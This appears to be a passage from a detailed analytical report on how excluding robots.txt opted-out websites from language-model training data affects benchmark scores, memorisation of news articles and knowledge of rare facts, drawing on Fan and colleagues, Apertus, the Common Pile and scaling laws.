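The compliant model has the higher average only because of Winogrande. Without that test, the non-compliant model averages 41.4 and the compliant one 41.1. The compliant model scores lower on five of the ten tests, higher on three and the same on two.

Removing newspapers and medical sites should not make a model much better at working out which noun a sentence refers to. The non-compliant model's 52.2% is also barely better than tossing a coin, so it may simply have had bad luck on this test. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, give the usual formula for how far luck with the questions can shift a score:

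```
margin = 1.96 × √( S × (1 − S) / N )
```

S is the share of correct answers and N is the number of questions. Across many sets of similar questions, a model's score would fall within this margin of its average about 95% of the time. Winogrande's standard test set has 1,267 questions, so the margin for one model is about 2.7 points. The margin for the difference between two models is larger by a factor of the square root of two, or about 3.9 points, because both scores can vary.

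The 5.3-point difference is larger than that. On a single test, luck with the questions would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. Across ten tests, the chance that luck would produce at least one difference that large is about 7%, which is unusual but not remarkable.

Dropping Winogrande after seeing the scores would be an unfair way to conclude that the compliant model is worse, because leaving out one test can change a close result. The median gap, which a single extreme score can't move much, is 0.25 points in favour of the non-compliant model. None of these summaries shows that either model is clearly better.

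CommonsenseQA can't show whether removing opted-out sites lowered model quality, because all three models do little better than guessing. Each question has five answers, so guessing scores 20%, and the models score between 20.2% and 20.8%. The format may be the cause, as small models often fail when they have to answer with a letter. Madaan and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, and these scored 25.9% on the lettered version of MMLU, where guessing scores 25%. The score rose to 37.5% when the researchers instead compared the probabilities the models gave to the full text of each answer.

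### One run of each model

Two models trained on the same corpus also get different scores, because training begins with random parameters and usually presents the text in a random order. Researchers can find out how much of a gap comes from the corpus by repeating each run with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting parameters and text order. *DataDecide* (2025), which compared 25 training corpora, trained each of its 1-billion-parameter models three times. Fan and colleagues trained each of their models once and gave no error bars.

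Other experiments give an idea of the missing error bars. Madaan and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their random starting parameters. Their results allow a comparison on five of the tests:

| Test | Gap in Fan and colleagues | Typical difference between two identical runs |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| PIQA | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| MMLU | 0.0 | 0.3 or 0.8, depending on the format |
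| HellaSwag | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Social IQA | −1.1 | 0.8 |

The right-hand column shows the standard deviation across the ten models, multiplied by the square root of two because each gap is a difference between two runs. None of the five gaps is much larger than the figure beside it. The comparison is rough because the ten models were almost five times the size of Fan and colleagues' models and were all trained on the text in the same order.

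Scores also change during a single training run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that ARC-Challenge scores varied by 1.7 points across the last 30 saved versions of a model with 1 billion parameters. Fan and colleagues could have closed or doubled their 1.3-point gap on that test by stopping training a little earlier or later.

Averaging over ten tests reduces this noise. If two identical runs typically differ by about one point on each test, and these differences are independent, their averages will typically differ by about 0.3 points. That is as large as the compliant model's lead when Winogrande is included or its deficit when Winogrande is excluded. So the experiment can't show whether removal lowers the average score by a few tenths of a point, but it would probably have detected a drop of a full point or more.

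### Both models read the same amount

Both models were trained on 100 billion tokens, about 2% of either version of FineWeb-Edu, so the 8% reduction in the corpus did not reduce the amount of training. If the training software sampled the corpus evenly, about 8 billion of the non-compliant model's tokens came from opted-out sites, and the compliant model was trained on about 8 billion tokens from other sites instead.

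The experiment therefore tests whether opted-out pages are better training material than the pages that replace them. For general knowledge, they appear to be not much better, if at all. This fits the finding that filtering barely changed the mix of topics in the corpus.

A developer who wants to train on the whole corpus has less text after filtering, and so must train for less time, find other text or repeat some pages. Even the longest run in the study used only 1.7 trillion tokens, so none of its results measures how much having less text lowers model quality.

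### Facts in tables and misleading claims

The ten general tests contain few questions about particular documented facts, so Fan and colleagues also used Pinocchio, a set of 20,713 questions that the model has to answer with "yes", "no" or "not sure enough". Hu, Chen and colleagues built it by turning claims from fact-checking datasets into questions (*Do Large Language Models Know about Facts?*, 2023).

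Fan and colleagues used six of its seven categories and found a noticeable gap in two, structural and adversarial questions. Structural questions concern facts that Wikipedia presents partly in tables and lists. Adversarial questions come from claims that people edited or wrote to deceive a model, for example by making a true statement false with a small change.

The researchers suggest that the compliant model does worse on structural questions because scientific and medical pages, which often come from sites that opt out, contain many tables. For the adversarial questions, they suggest that newspaper articles help a model resist falsehoods. Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison can't confirm them because the filter removed all these kinds of pages together.

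The sampling margins are fairly wide here too. Hu and colleagues list 3,944 structural and 1,736 adversarial questions. By the same formula, a gap between two models would have to exceed about 2.2 points on the structural questions and 3.3 on the adversarial ones to be distinguishable from chance in the choice of questions. These thresholds are somewhat too strict, because both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. Comparing the models question by question would detect smaller gaps.

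Small models also do badly on this test. "No" is the correct answer to 49.5% of the structural questions and 53.1% of the adversarial ones. In one of Hu and colleagues' tests, Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 44.1% and 43.2%, worse than if it had always answered "no". In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a gap in scores may reflect a change in how often it answers "no" as much as a loss of knowledge.

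### A corpus without news sites

The third model in the table of general tests shows what might happen if many more newspapers opted out. Fan and colleagues removed the pages of 1,158 news publishers listed on homepages.news from the compliant corpus. This cut a further 4% of the tokens, so the two filters together removed almost 12% of the original corpus.

The average score didn't fall when newspapers were removed. The study gives it as 42.6, but the ten scores of the model trained without newspapers average 42.75, the same as the compliant model's. That model's ARC-Challenge score rose by 2.3 points when newspapers were removed. A model seems unlikely to learn so much more school science from a corpus without newspapers, so the rise is another sign of how much the scores vary by chance.

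The researchers expected newspapers to matter most for two other Pinocchio categories, temporal questions (about facts that change) and real-world questions (mostly about political claims). Scores did not fall in those categories either. The researchers think the model learned the same facts from republished articles and other sources.

That is a reasonable explanation for well-known facts, but neither set of questions tests knowledge of local facts that only one source reported. The temporal questions come from edits to Wikipedia, and the real-world ones come from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site that covers claims already in wide circulation. If the Northport Gazette were the only newspaper to report the details of a harbour plan, a model trained without the Gazette would have nowhere else to learn them.

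Using FineWeb-Edu may also understate the value of news, because much daily reporting would not have passed its filter for educational pages. A developer who starts from a less selective corpus could lose more news. The 1,158 publishers are also only a sample of the world's news sites, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge this by calling the list a proxy.

### Putting removed text back during the cooldown

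Fan and colleagues used their second method to find out which kinds of removed text matter. It relies on the learning rate, which sets how strongly each batch of text changes the model's parameters. In their schedule, the rate rises briefly at the start, stays constant for most of the run, then falls to a tenth of that value during the cooldown.

Because the learning rate is constant until the cooldown, researchers can save the model just before the cooldown and finish training it several times with different text. In the shorter experiment, they trained a model on 90 billion compliant tokens and finished each version with 10 billion more. In the longer one, they used 1.6 trillion tokens followed by 100 billion.

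Training the four versions compared in the longer experiment took 2 trillion tokens in total, while training four models from scratch would have taken 6.8 trillion.

One version finished on compliant text alone. The others finished on the same text plus pages from major sites that had opted out: ten news sites, nine medical sites or six sites about mathematics and science. In each cell below, the first score is from the shorter experiment and the second from the longer one:

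| Text in the cooldown | Reuters-QA | Pinocchio, temporal | PubMedQA | Pinocchio, domain-specific | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant only | 52.9 / 65.1 | 53.0 / 52.8 | 57.4 / 61.4 | 41.5 / 44.5 | 88.4 / 90.0 |
| With news | 52.5 / 64.6 | 54.2 / 54.1 | 57.2 / 61.2 | 41.3 / 44.7 | 89.4 / 90.2 |
| With medicine | 51.7 / 65.1 | 54.3 / 53.0 | 57.0 / 63.0 | 42.1 / 46.9 | 88.8 / 90.0 |
| With mathematics and science | 52.7 / 65.3 | 52.8 / 51.9 | 56.6 / 61.6 | 41.6 / 45.6 | 89.0 / 90.0 |

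The first two tests are meant to show the value of news, the next two that of medical text, and SciQ that of science.

The models saw very little of the added text. Fan and colleagues mixed it in at its natural proportion, and the medical sites supply only about 10 billion tokens, compared with 4.5 trillion compliant ones. If the software sampled the mixture evenly, the medical sites contributed about 220 million of the 100 billion tokens in the longer cooldown, mathematics and science sites about 31 million, and news sites about 22 million. The amounts in the shorter cooldown were a tenth of these, so the ten news sites contributed only about 2 million tokens to the news version.

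### The medical result

Fan and colleagues see a consistent signal only in medicine. In the longer experiment, adding medical text raised the PubMedQA score from 61.4 to 63.0. It also raised the score on Pinocchio's domain-specific questions, which cover health and science, from 44.5 to 46.9.

The 1.6-point gain on PubMedQA is weak evidence. In this benchmark, a model reads a research question and the summary of a medical paper without its conclusion, then answers "yes", "no" or "maybe". The test set has 500 questions, according to *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025), so the gain amounts to eight more correct answers. It could be due to chance, since the margin of error is about 4.3 points for a single score and about 6 points for the difference between two models.

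A question-by-question comparison would narrow this margin, but probably not enough to rule out chance. Suppose the medical text led the model to correct 30 wrong answers but miss 22 questions it had previously got right, for a net gain of eight. Fifty-two fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly about a third of the time.

PubMedQA is also a poor test of stored medical knowledge, because the model is given most of the relevant abstract. *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and Liu, 2019) reports that always giving the most common answer scores 55.2% and that a single human scores 78.0%. The models in the shorter experiment scored about 57%, barely better than always giving the most common answer.

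A gain on PubMedQA could even come from the model having seen the answers in training. The questions come from PubMed, a database of medical research that lists papers from BioMed Central, one of the nine medical sites. The added pages may therefore include some of the test's papers, with the conclusions that PubMedQA leaves out.

The result on the domain-specific questions is stronger. A gain of 2.4 points on 2,608 questions means about 63 more correct answers. If the two models' errors were independent, the margin of error for the difference would be about 2.7 points, slightly more than the gain. But the models share most of their training and answer the same questions, so the true margin is probably smaller and may well be below 2.4 points.

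But the starting score is poor here as well. The compliant model scored 44.5%, and always answering "yes" would score 44.3%, because "yes" is the correct answer to 1,156 of the questions. A small change in the model's tendency to answer "yes" could move its score without any change in its medical knowledge.

The two experiments also gave different results. In the shorter one, medical text lowered the PubMedQA score by 0.4 points and raised the domain-specific score by only 0.6. Counting both tests in both experiments, the version with medical text scored highest in three of the four comparisons. If all four versions were equally good, a given version would do at least that well about one time in twenty.

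Fan and colleagues' from-scratch comparison doesn't support the result, even though the non-compliant model trained on all the removed medical text in its natural proportion. The noticeable gaps were in structural and adversarial questions, not domain-specific ones. The length of training doesn't offer a simple explanation either. The researchers found that the gap across Pinocchio as a whole was less prominent after the longer training, while the gap on domain-specific questions grew.

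A loss in medicine is still plausible, because a specialist article has fewer substitutes elsewhere than a report of a national event. The result is a reason for a developer building a medical model to run a larger test, but it does not establish that removing these sites lowers performance by two points.

### News and science

When news was added, scores on Reuters-QA, a test based on articles that the news agency Reuters published from 2021 onwards, fell by 0.4 points in the shorter experiment and 0.5 in the longer one. Reuters was not among the ten news sites added, so the model could benefit only if those sites had covered the same events.

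The results on temporal questions are less clear. With news added, the score rose by 1.2 points in the shorter experiment and 1.3 in the longer one. Fan and colleagues treat this as noise, which is reasonable for the shorter experiment, where the same score rose by 1.3 points with medical text added. But in the longer experiment, only the news version improved by more than 0.2 points.

With 3,296 questions, the margin of error for such a difference is about 2.4 points, so a gain of 1.3 could easily be luck. But relative to its margin, this gain is larger than the PubMedQA gain that the researchers count as part of a signal. Treating the two consistently would mean calling both uncertain. All the versions also score below the 57.6% that a model would get by always answering "yes", so it is hard to interpret either gain as knowledge of current events.

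The researchers tested science knowledge with SciQ, whose questions come from 28 textbooks ranging from elementary school to introductory college level. In the shorter experiment, adding mathematics and science pages raised the score from 88.4 to 89.0, a smaller gain than from adding news. In the longer experiment, the score stayed at 90.0. A model can learn these textbook facts from many other websites. None of the questions requires a proof or a calculation, for which a site like Stack Exchange might be more useful.

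All these null results are less informative because so little text was restored. News made up about 22 million of the cooldown's 100 billion tokens, or one in 4,500, and even valuable text might have no measurable effect in that amount. Restoring the biggest opted-out news and science sites at their natural share, at the end of training, made no clear difference to scores on these tests. A developer who deliberately used much more of this text during the cooldown might get a different result.

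### Memorised New York Times articles

Publishers who opt out may care more about whether a model can reproduce their articles than about its test scores. Fan and colleagues therefore sampled 12,800 New York Times articles from the non-compliant corpus. They gave each model the first 256 tokens of an article, let it continue the text and looked for the longest passage that matched the original word for word.

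The longest match averaged 23.11 characters for the non-compliant model and 21.27 for the compliant one, so removal shortened it by less than two characters. Both averages are about four or five English words. Fan and colleagues followed the method of *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (Freeman, Rippe and colleagues, 2024), which also measures matches in characters.

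Chance in the choice of articles probably doesn't explain the drop. Scores also fell when the researchers gave the models 128 tokens of each article (from 21.76 to 20.53) or 512 tokens (from 22.03 to 20.38), and averages over thousands of articles are quite precise. A second measure, BLEU, which scores the overlap in short word sequences, fell as well.

However, neither average suggests the models had memorised the articles. Two texts on the same subject often share a phrase such as "the president of the United States". When Freeman and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on articles published after its training, the longest match still averaged 27 to 29 characters. *LLMs and Memorization* (2024) cites research in which chance matches in newspaper articles reached about 100 characters, and assumes memorisation only above 160. The averages could hide a few long copies, but they show that neither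 model typically copied articles wholesale.

The compliant model could also have been trained on some Times text, because the filter doesn't remove copies on other websites. The comparison therefore measures the effect of removing only the newspaper's own site.

#### Recognising an article and knowing its facts

Fan and colleagues made two more tests from the articles, each with 1,000 four-choice questions. In the first, the model reads an excerpt and picks the original continuation over three altered versions. The non-compliant model chose correctly 50.6% of the time and the compliant model 48.6%. In the second, the model answers questions about events or details in the articles. The non-compliant model scored 28.9% and the compliant model 27.5%, compared with 25% for guessing.

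The researchers conclude from the second result that a model loses specific knowledge from the Times through compliance. The evidence is weak. The difference is 14 questions out of 1,000, or 1.4 percentage points, which is within the margin of error of about 4 points. The two-point difference in recognising continuations is also within its margin of error.

The other models do not show a steady pattern either:

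| Training text | Longest match (characters) | Correct continuation (%) | Factual questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-compliant throughout | 23.11 | 50.6 | 28.9 |
| Compliant throughout | 21.27 | 48.6 | 27.5 |
| Compliant, no news sites | 21.06 | 48.9 | 27.3 |
| Compliant, then non-compliant in the cooldown | 21.74 | 50.4 | 26.9 |
| Compliant, then opted-out news added in the cooldown | 21.33 | 48.4 | 28.0 |

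All of these models were trained on 100 billion tokens. Switching to the full non-compliant corpus for the cooldown slightly lowered the factual score, which should have risen if Times articles supplied the missing knowledge. Removing all the listed news sites lowered the score by only 0.2 points.

Training longer on compliant text improved the score more than including opted-out sites did. After 1.7 trillion compliant tokens, the model answered 30.2% of the factual questions correctly, more than the non-compliant model had after 100 billion tokens. Adding opted-out news during the longer run's cooldown left the score almost unchanged, at 30.1%.

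Answering the factual questions may not depend much on having read the Times. DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the questions, answered 91.7% correctly without seeing the articles and 99.0% with them. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 89.8% without the articles. These much larger models may have been trained on the articles, learned the facts elsewhere or worked out which answer was most plausible. A better test of what a newspaper contributes would use facts that appeared only in that newspaper.

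### Limits that the researchers state

Fan and colleagues recommend that developers follow robots.txt restrictions but note several limits to their findings. Their compliant corpus still contains republished copies of restricted text, so the measured gap in model quality may be smaller than it would be if a developer could remove every copy.

They also say that they could not properly test mathematics and science. Models of this size reason too poorly to answer demanding questions, and SciQ mainly tests recall. Their experiments may therefore have missed a gap in these subjects.

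Fan and colleagues consider the size of their models the most important limit of their study. A model with 1.5 billion parameters can store relatively little of its training text, and its test scores are noisy. They note that larger models memorise text faster and more readily, so the short matches with Times articles may reflect the models' small capacity. By the same reasoning, a larger model might gain more from specialist pages and therefore lose more when they are removed. Fan and colleagues had the budget of a university group and left this question open, although Hernández-Cano and colleagues have since trained models of up to 70 billion parameters on filtered text.

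## Do the results hold for larger models and stricter removals?

Nobody has published a comparison of two large models that differ only in whether their training data includes opted-out sites. The Apertus models, which use an opt-out filter, come closest in size. The 8-billion-parameter version performs about as well as other open models of its size, but it differs from them in many ways besides the filter. Other researchers have removed far more text than the opt-outs would, training only on openly licensed works or on works published before 1931. Their models keep most general language skills but do worse on everyday and modern knowledge.

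### Apertus beside other open models

The first Apertus models trained on 15 trillion tokens, 150 times as many as most of Fan and colleagues' small models did. Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared them with other models before any chatbot training. On six tests of language understanding, Apertus 8B averaged 65.8%, against 65.4% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 64.0% for OLMo 2 7B from the Allen Institute for AI. On seven tests of factual knowledge, it averaged 56.9%, ahead of Llama (53.2%) and OLMo (51.6%) but behind Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B (58.6%). Several of the factual tests cover regional knowledge in many languages, which suits Apertus because about 40% of its training text is not in English.

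Apertus 70B did less well for its size. It matched Llama 3.1 70B on language understanding (67.5% vs. 67.3%) but scored almost eight points lower on factual knowledge (58.9% vs. 66.7%). OLMo 2 32B, with less than half as many parameters, also scored higher on factual knowledge (62.0%).

We would expect this pattern if larger models lose more when opted-out pages are removed, as Fan and colleagues thought possible. But Apertus 70B also scored lower than Apertus 8B on school science (70.6% versus 72.7%) and on a quiz about Switzerland (60.2% versus 62.1%). The two models trained on nearly the same filtered text, so missing pages can't explain why the larger one did worse. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspected that they had set the 70B model's learning rate too low.

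Later work supports that suspicion. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, describe how they continued training both models on text, images and audio, with about 4 trillion more tokens for the 8B model and 2 trillion for the 70B. They doubled the 70B model's peak learning rate after finding that this worked better in trials. Their averages come from a new set of tests, so they are not comparable with the scores above:

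| Model | Language understanding (%) | Factual knowledge (%) | Reasoning, mathematics and code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 66.9 | 43.8 | 34.0 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 66.6 | 43.5 | 53.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 61.9 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| Marin 8B | 67.1 | 42.9 | 43.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.6 | 42.1 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 69.6 | 60.1 | 71.9 |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 68.1 | 44.4 | 42.6 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 69.8 | 47.3 | 58.3 |
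| OLMo 3 32B | 67.7 | 51.5 | 67.5 |
| Marin 32B | 68.9 | 49.7 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 73.3 | 67.7 | 82.8 |

The last column covers mathematics, where the opt-out filter removes an unusually large share of web pages. Apertus 1.0 was weak in mathematics, but the filter did not cause most of that weakness. Apertus 1.5 8B gained 19 points under the same opt-out rule after its developers raised mathematics and code to about 41% of the text in the cooldown.

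Qwen3.5 is far ahead of every other model in the table. Alibaba publishes the model's parameters but not its training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of its lead comes from pages that Apertus leaves out. OLMo 3 and Marin build on ordinary Common Crawl text and trail Qwen3.5 by similar margins at the smaller size, which suggests that opt-outs explain little of the lead.

The 70B model still lags in factual knowledge. It scores 47.3%, about four points below OLMo 3 32B and one point below K2-V2 (48.4%), a fully open model of the same size. The opt-outs could have contributed to either gap.

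### Too many differences for a controlled test

Several other choices could have lowered Apertus's scores. Its developers discarded the 5% of documents that a classifier rated most toxic in each of nine languages, replaced email addresses and bank account numbers with markers, and used only permissively licensed code. They also trained it on text in more than 1,800 languages, which left less room for English, the language of most of the tests.

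Hernández-Cano and colleagues made other choices that raised the scores. They used a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters) and a new activation function (a small formula inside each layer). To test the whole design, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same text used early in OLMo 2 7B's training. Their model needed 30% fewer tokens to predict the text as well as OLMo 2 7B did. An improvement of that size could easily hide the effect of losing 8% of the English corpus.

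The developers trained models with and without the opt-out filter, but not in matching pairs. They tested data mixtures on a 1.5-billion-parameter model without the filter, then repeated most of the trials on a model twice that size, with the filter applied.

Apertus therefore shows that a developer can apply opt-outs to data from all past years and still build a competitive open model. The removals could still have lowered its scores by a few points on some subjects. The base-model comparisons don't give a separate score for medicine, where Fan and colleagues saw the clearest sign of a loss.

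### Models trained only on openly licensed text

An opt-out filter keeps every page whose owner has not refused, and stricter rules remove far more. Xu and colleagues found that dropping sites on the opt-out list removed about 2% of MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with their images, while keeping only sites in the project's database of robots.txt files would have removed about 96%.

Some researchers go further and use only text whose owners have allowed anyone to reuse it, or whose copyright has expired. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books, program code and Wikipedia. They searched 52 Common Crawl releases for pages with a Creative Commons licence and checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand, because the licence on a page may cover only a single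 photograph.

They then trained two models with 7 billion parameters, called Comma, and compared them with models of the same size and training length whose developers had used unlicensed text:

- **Comma trained on 1 trillion tokens** beat rivals such as the first Llama and MPT-7B on more than half of the tests. It did well on exam questions, school science and programming. It fell behind on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test how everyday situations continue and how to do practical tasks.
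- **Comma trained on 2 trillion tokens** was competitive with Llama 2, an early OLMo and DeepSeek's first language model. The researchers reached this length by running through the same mixture about twice, so the model saw some sources up to 16 times.

The rival models date from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model trained on 36 trillion tokens, scored higher than Comma on most tests. That comparison is weak evidence of the effect of restricting training data by licence, because Qwen3 was trained on at least 18 times as many tokens.

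Kandpal and colleagues' smaller experiment better isolates the effect of the training text. They trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models, each on 28 billion tokens from a different corpus. The model trained on FineWeb, ordinary filtered web text, did best on most tests. The Common Pile model did best on exam questions and school science, but clearly worse than the FineWeb model on everyday reasoning tests such as HellaSwag. One likely reason is that HellaSwag scores depend on text about hobbies and sports, personal blogs and tutorials, which people seldom publish under an open licence.

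The same experiment included three other open corpora, and the Common Pile model beat all three on every test. The Open License Corpus is much smaller than the Common Pile, at 0.85 terabytes. KL3M consists almost entirely of government documents. Common Corpus is broader and covers many languages. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) report in *Common Corpus* that it contains about 2 trillion tokens and that their two models, with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters, performed comparably to others of their size. All the models in Kandpal and colleagues' experiment trained on the same number of tokens, so the differences between these openly licensed corpora come from what the text contains.

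*Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduces a successor, TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on Common Pile text. The ranking stayed much the same. TinyComma beat the other models of its size trained on permissively licensed text, but trailed the larger Comma models and models trained without that restriction.

#### A different removal, not just a larger one

The Common Pile contains some of the text that an opt-out filter removes. Kandpal and colleagues included Stack Exchange's questions and answers because the site lets anyone reuse them with credit, but Fan and colleagues' filter removed the site because it blocks AI crawlers. Similarly, the Common Pile has openly licensed medical papers from PubMed Central, a public archive, while the filter drops BioMed Central's website.

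Comma's good results in science therefore don't show that a model can do without the scientific sites that opt out. They are better evidence about the effect of losing commercial newspapers, health guides and ordinary blogs, because the Common Pile contains almost none of these.

### Removing a whole kind of source and training again

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre and colleagues removed one kind of source at a time, such as books or web pages, and retrained. They found that varied collections of web text and books were the most broadly useful. More recent experiments still remove broad categories rather than single websites.

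Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025), in *MixtureVitae*, built a corpus of 211 billion tokens from permissively licensed text, government websites and synthetic text (written by other language models). They trained three models on 100 billion tokens each: one on the full mixture, one without the web pages, and one without the instruction, reasoning and mathematics data, much of it synthetic. The model trained on the full mixture scored 47% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, compared with 41% without the web pages and 3% without the instruction data. The average score on ten general tests also fell less without the web pages than without the instruction data.

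For skills such as arithmetic, then, a developer can gain more from a targeted collection of exercises than from a large part of the web. But the web pages in this corpus came mostly from government sites and sites with open licences, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of losing newspapers or medical sites.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared whole corpora, using 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 300 billion tokens. Their model's average score across ten tests caught up with that of the model trained on FineWeb-Edu. On HellaSwag, PIQA and two other tests, it still scored lower than the models trained on ordinary web corpora, much as the Common Pile's model did.

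In the most extreme removal, described in *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model only on English text published before 1931, which is out of copyright in the United States. They also trained a twin on FineWeb. According to the twin's model page, talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*, both models have the same design and were trained on 260 billion tokens.

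The historical model performed similarly to its twin on core language understanding and on work with numbers. It did worse on knowledge, as expected, because its training data contained nothing about the past 95 years. When the researchers dropped questions that would have made no sense in 1930, the gap roughly halved. They attribute the rest to differences in subject matter and to errors in the scanned text. In separate trials of the effect of such errors, models trained on raw machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works.

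Filtering by date also let through some facts from after the cutoff. An earlier version of the model contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current one contains some details of the Second World War. Such facts can get past the filter in misdated documents or in modern introductions to old books, just as a newspaper's facts get past a filter on web addresses in republished articles.

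The results of these experiments are fairly consistent with one another. A model can learn grammar from many kinds of text, and a developer can write exercises to teach it arithmetic, but it has fewer ways to make up for missing text about everyday life or recent events.

### How much does the lost quantity matter?

Fan and colleagues did not measure the effect of simply having 8% less text, but a formula can estimate it. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, among them one called Chinchilla, and fitted this equation to the results:

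```
L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28
```

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The first number is the loss that would remain however large N and D became.

Losing 8% of the tokens affects only the last term. It multiplies D by 0.92, which multiplies the term by 1 / 0.92^0.28, or about 1.0236. The term therefore grows by 2.36%, whatever the size of the model:

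| Tokens before removal | Last term before | Last term after | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 0.3416 | 0.3497 | 0.008 |
| 15 trillion | 0.0840 | 0.0860 | 0.002 |

A rise of 0.008 in loss lowers the probability that the model gives to the correct next token by about 0.8% on average, for example from 10% to 9.92%. Design choices can matter more. In one of Hernández-Cano and colleagues' trials, the new activation function lowered the loss of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens from 2.037 to 1.997. This decrease is five times as large as the predicted increase from losing 8% of the text.

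The constants are in doubt. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI reanalysed the Chinchilla data and found that the published equation fitted it poorly. The last term in their version is about 2085 / D^0.366, which reduces the predicted rises to about 0.006 at 100 billion tokens and 0.001 at 15 trillion. All these figures are averages over ordinary web text, and the second row extrapolates well beyond the training lengths in the original experiments.

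#### Repeating what remains

A developer can avoid even this small loss by using some of the remaining text twice. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text up to about four times is nearly as good as training on new text, and that the benefit of further repetition then fades. They also proposed a formula for the value of repeated tokens.

If a developer has 100 billion tokens and loses 8 billion to opt-outs, it can restore the original length of training by repeating 8 billion of the remaining 92 billion. Those repeated tokens are worth about 7.98 billion new ones by Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, so the developer recovers nearly all of the loss.

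Repeating the remaining data helps less after a much stricter removal. Kandpal and colleagues warned that making 16 passes through some sources was excessive and that their 2-trillion-token model was probably not the best possible use of the Common Pile.

### Why the formula misses rare facts

The Chinchilla formula treats tokens as interchangeable. It predicts the same loss whether a developer removes every page about one disease or the same number of tokens at random. Opt-outs aren't random, because they depend on who owns a site.

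Suppose the details of the harbour plan that only the Northport Gazette reported make up ten tokens in every billion of the text used to measure the loss. For a model trained without the Gazette, the loss on each of those tokens might be higher by 5, making the model about 150 times less likely to produce the right word. The average loss would rise by only 0.00000005, which is too little to detect in a training run, but someone who asked the model about the harbour plan would get a wrong answer. Repeating other pages would not help, because none of them contains the details.

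Opted-out sites may matter more for rare facts than their share of tokens suggests. SimpleQA, a test from OpenAI, consists of short questions about obscure subjects, such as how many games a certain basketball player appeared in. When Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cleaned up the test at Google for *SimpleQA Verified*, one step was to drop questions whose reference pages belonged to publishers that use robots.txt controls against Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. This removed 809 of 2,664 questions, or 30.4%, compared with the 8% of tokens that opt-outs removed from FineWeb-Edu.

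The two percentages measure different things. People chose the reference pages when they wrote the questions, and a fact may also appear on sites they didn't cite. The score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed when some questions were dropped, rising from 54.4 to 55.0. If the score behaves roughly like an average, the model scored about 53 on the dropped questions, almost as high as on the others. It may have learned the facts from other sites or from copies made before the publishers opted out.

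Dropping these questions respected the publishers' choices, but it also made the test less useful for measuring how much removal harms model quality. A researcher would need such questions to check whether a compliant model has lost rare facts.

### What remains unknown about leading models

Companies with the most capable models don't publish their training corpora, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison with and without opted-out sites. Langlais and colleagues report that the publicly documented models of 2025 trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens. At that scale, the scaling formula predicts a negligible change in average loss from removing those sites. Larger models could lose either more or less rare knowledge than smaller ones. A larger model can store more facts that appear only once or twice, so removal could eliminate more of what it would have learned, but a larger corpus is also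 more likely to contain another copy.

A direct test would be expensive, but it would not require training a large model twice from the beginning. Hernández-Cano and colleagues have released intermediate versions of Apertus. Researchers with enough computing power could take one from just before the cooldown and finish training it twice, once with the removed pages and once without, as Fan and colleagues did with their small models. That would measure what seeing the pages late in training adds at 8 or 70 billion parameters, but not the effect of having them throughout.

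#### Synthetic data

Synthetic text can replace many exercises and explanations. Nguyen and colleagues' final 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 53% of the GSM8K problems, while models of the same design trained on ordinary web corpora solved 2% or 3%. But a model can't include the Gazette's harbour details in synthetic text unless it has learned them or the developer provides them.

If it did learn them from the Gazette, the newspaper's information returns to the corpus in new words, and a filter on web addresses will not catch it. Nguyen and colleagues required permissive licences for the models that wrote their synthetic text. Such a licence covers the use of the model but does not show that the model's training text excluded opted-out pages. Kandpal and colleagues left synthetic text out of the Common Pile because its legal position was unsettled.

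#### Licensed data

A developer can also pay for the missing text. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi S, whose developers licensed a corpus from Genios, a German press and business database. The corpus supplied 1.3% of the tokens in the first phase of training. The developers could not publish it with the rest of their data, so other researchers can't fully reproduce the model. The report does not compare Soofi S with a version trained without the corpus.

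A licence lets the developer train on the publisher's own text again, including facts that appear nowhere else. It helps only if the publisher is willing to sell and the developer can afford the price, so it is less useful for thousands of small sites.

#### Search at the time of use

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. If the Gazette refuses training but allows AI search, a chatbot can find the harbour article when a reader asks about it. The answer can then include the fact even though it is missing from the model, and can link to the newspaper.

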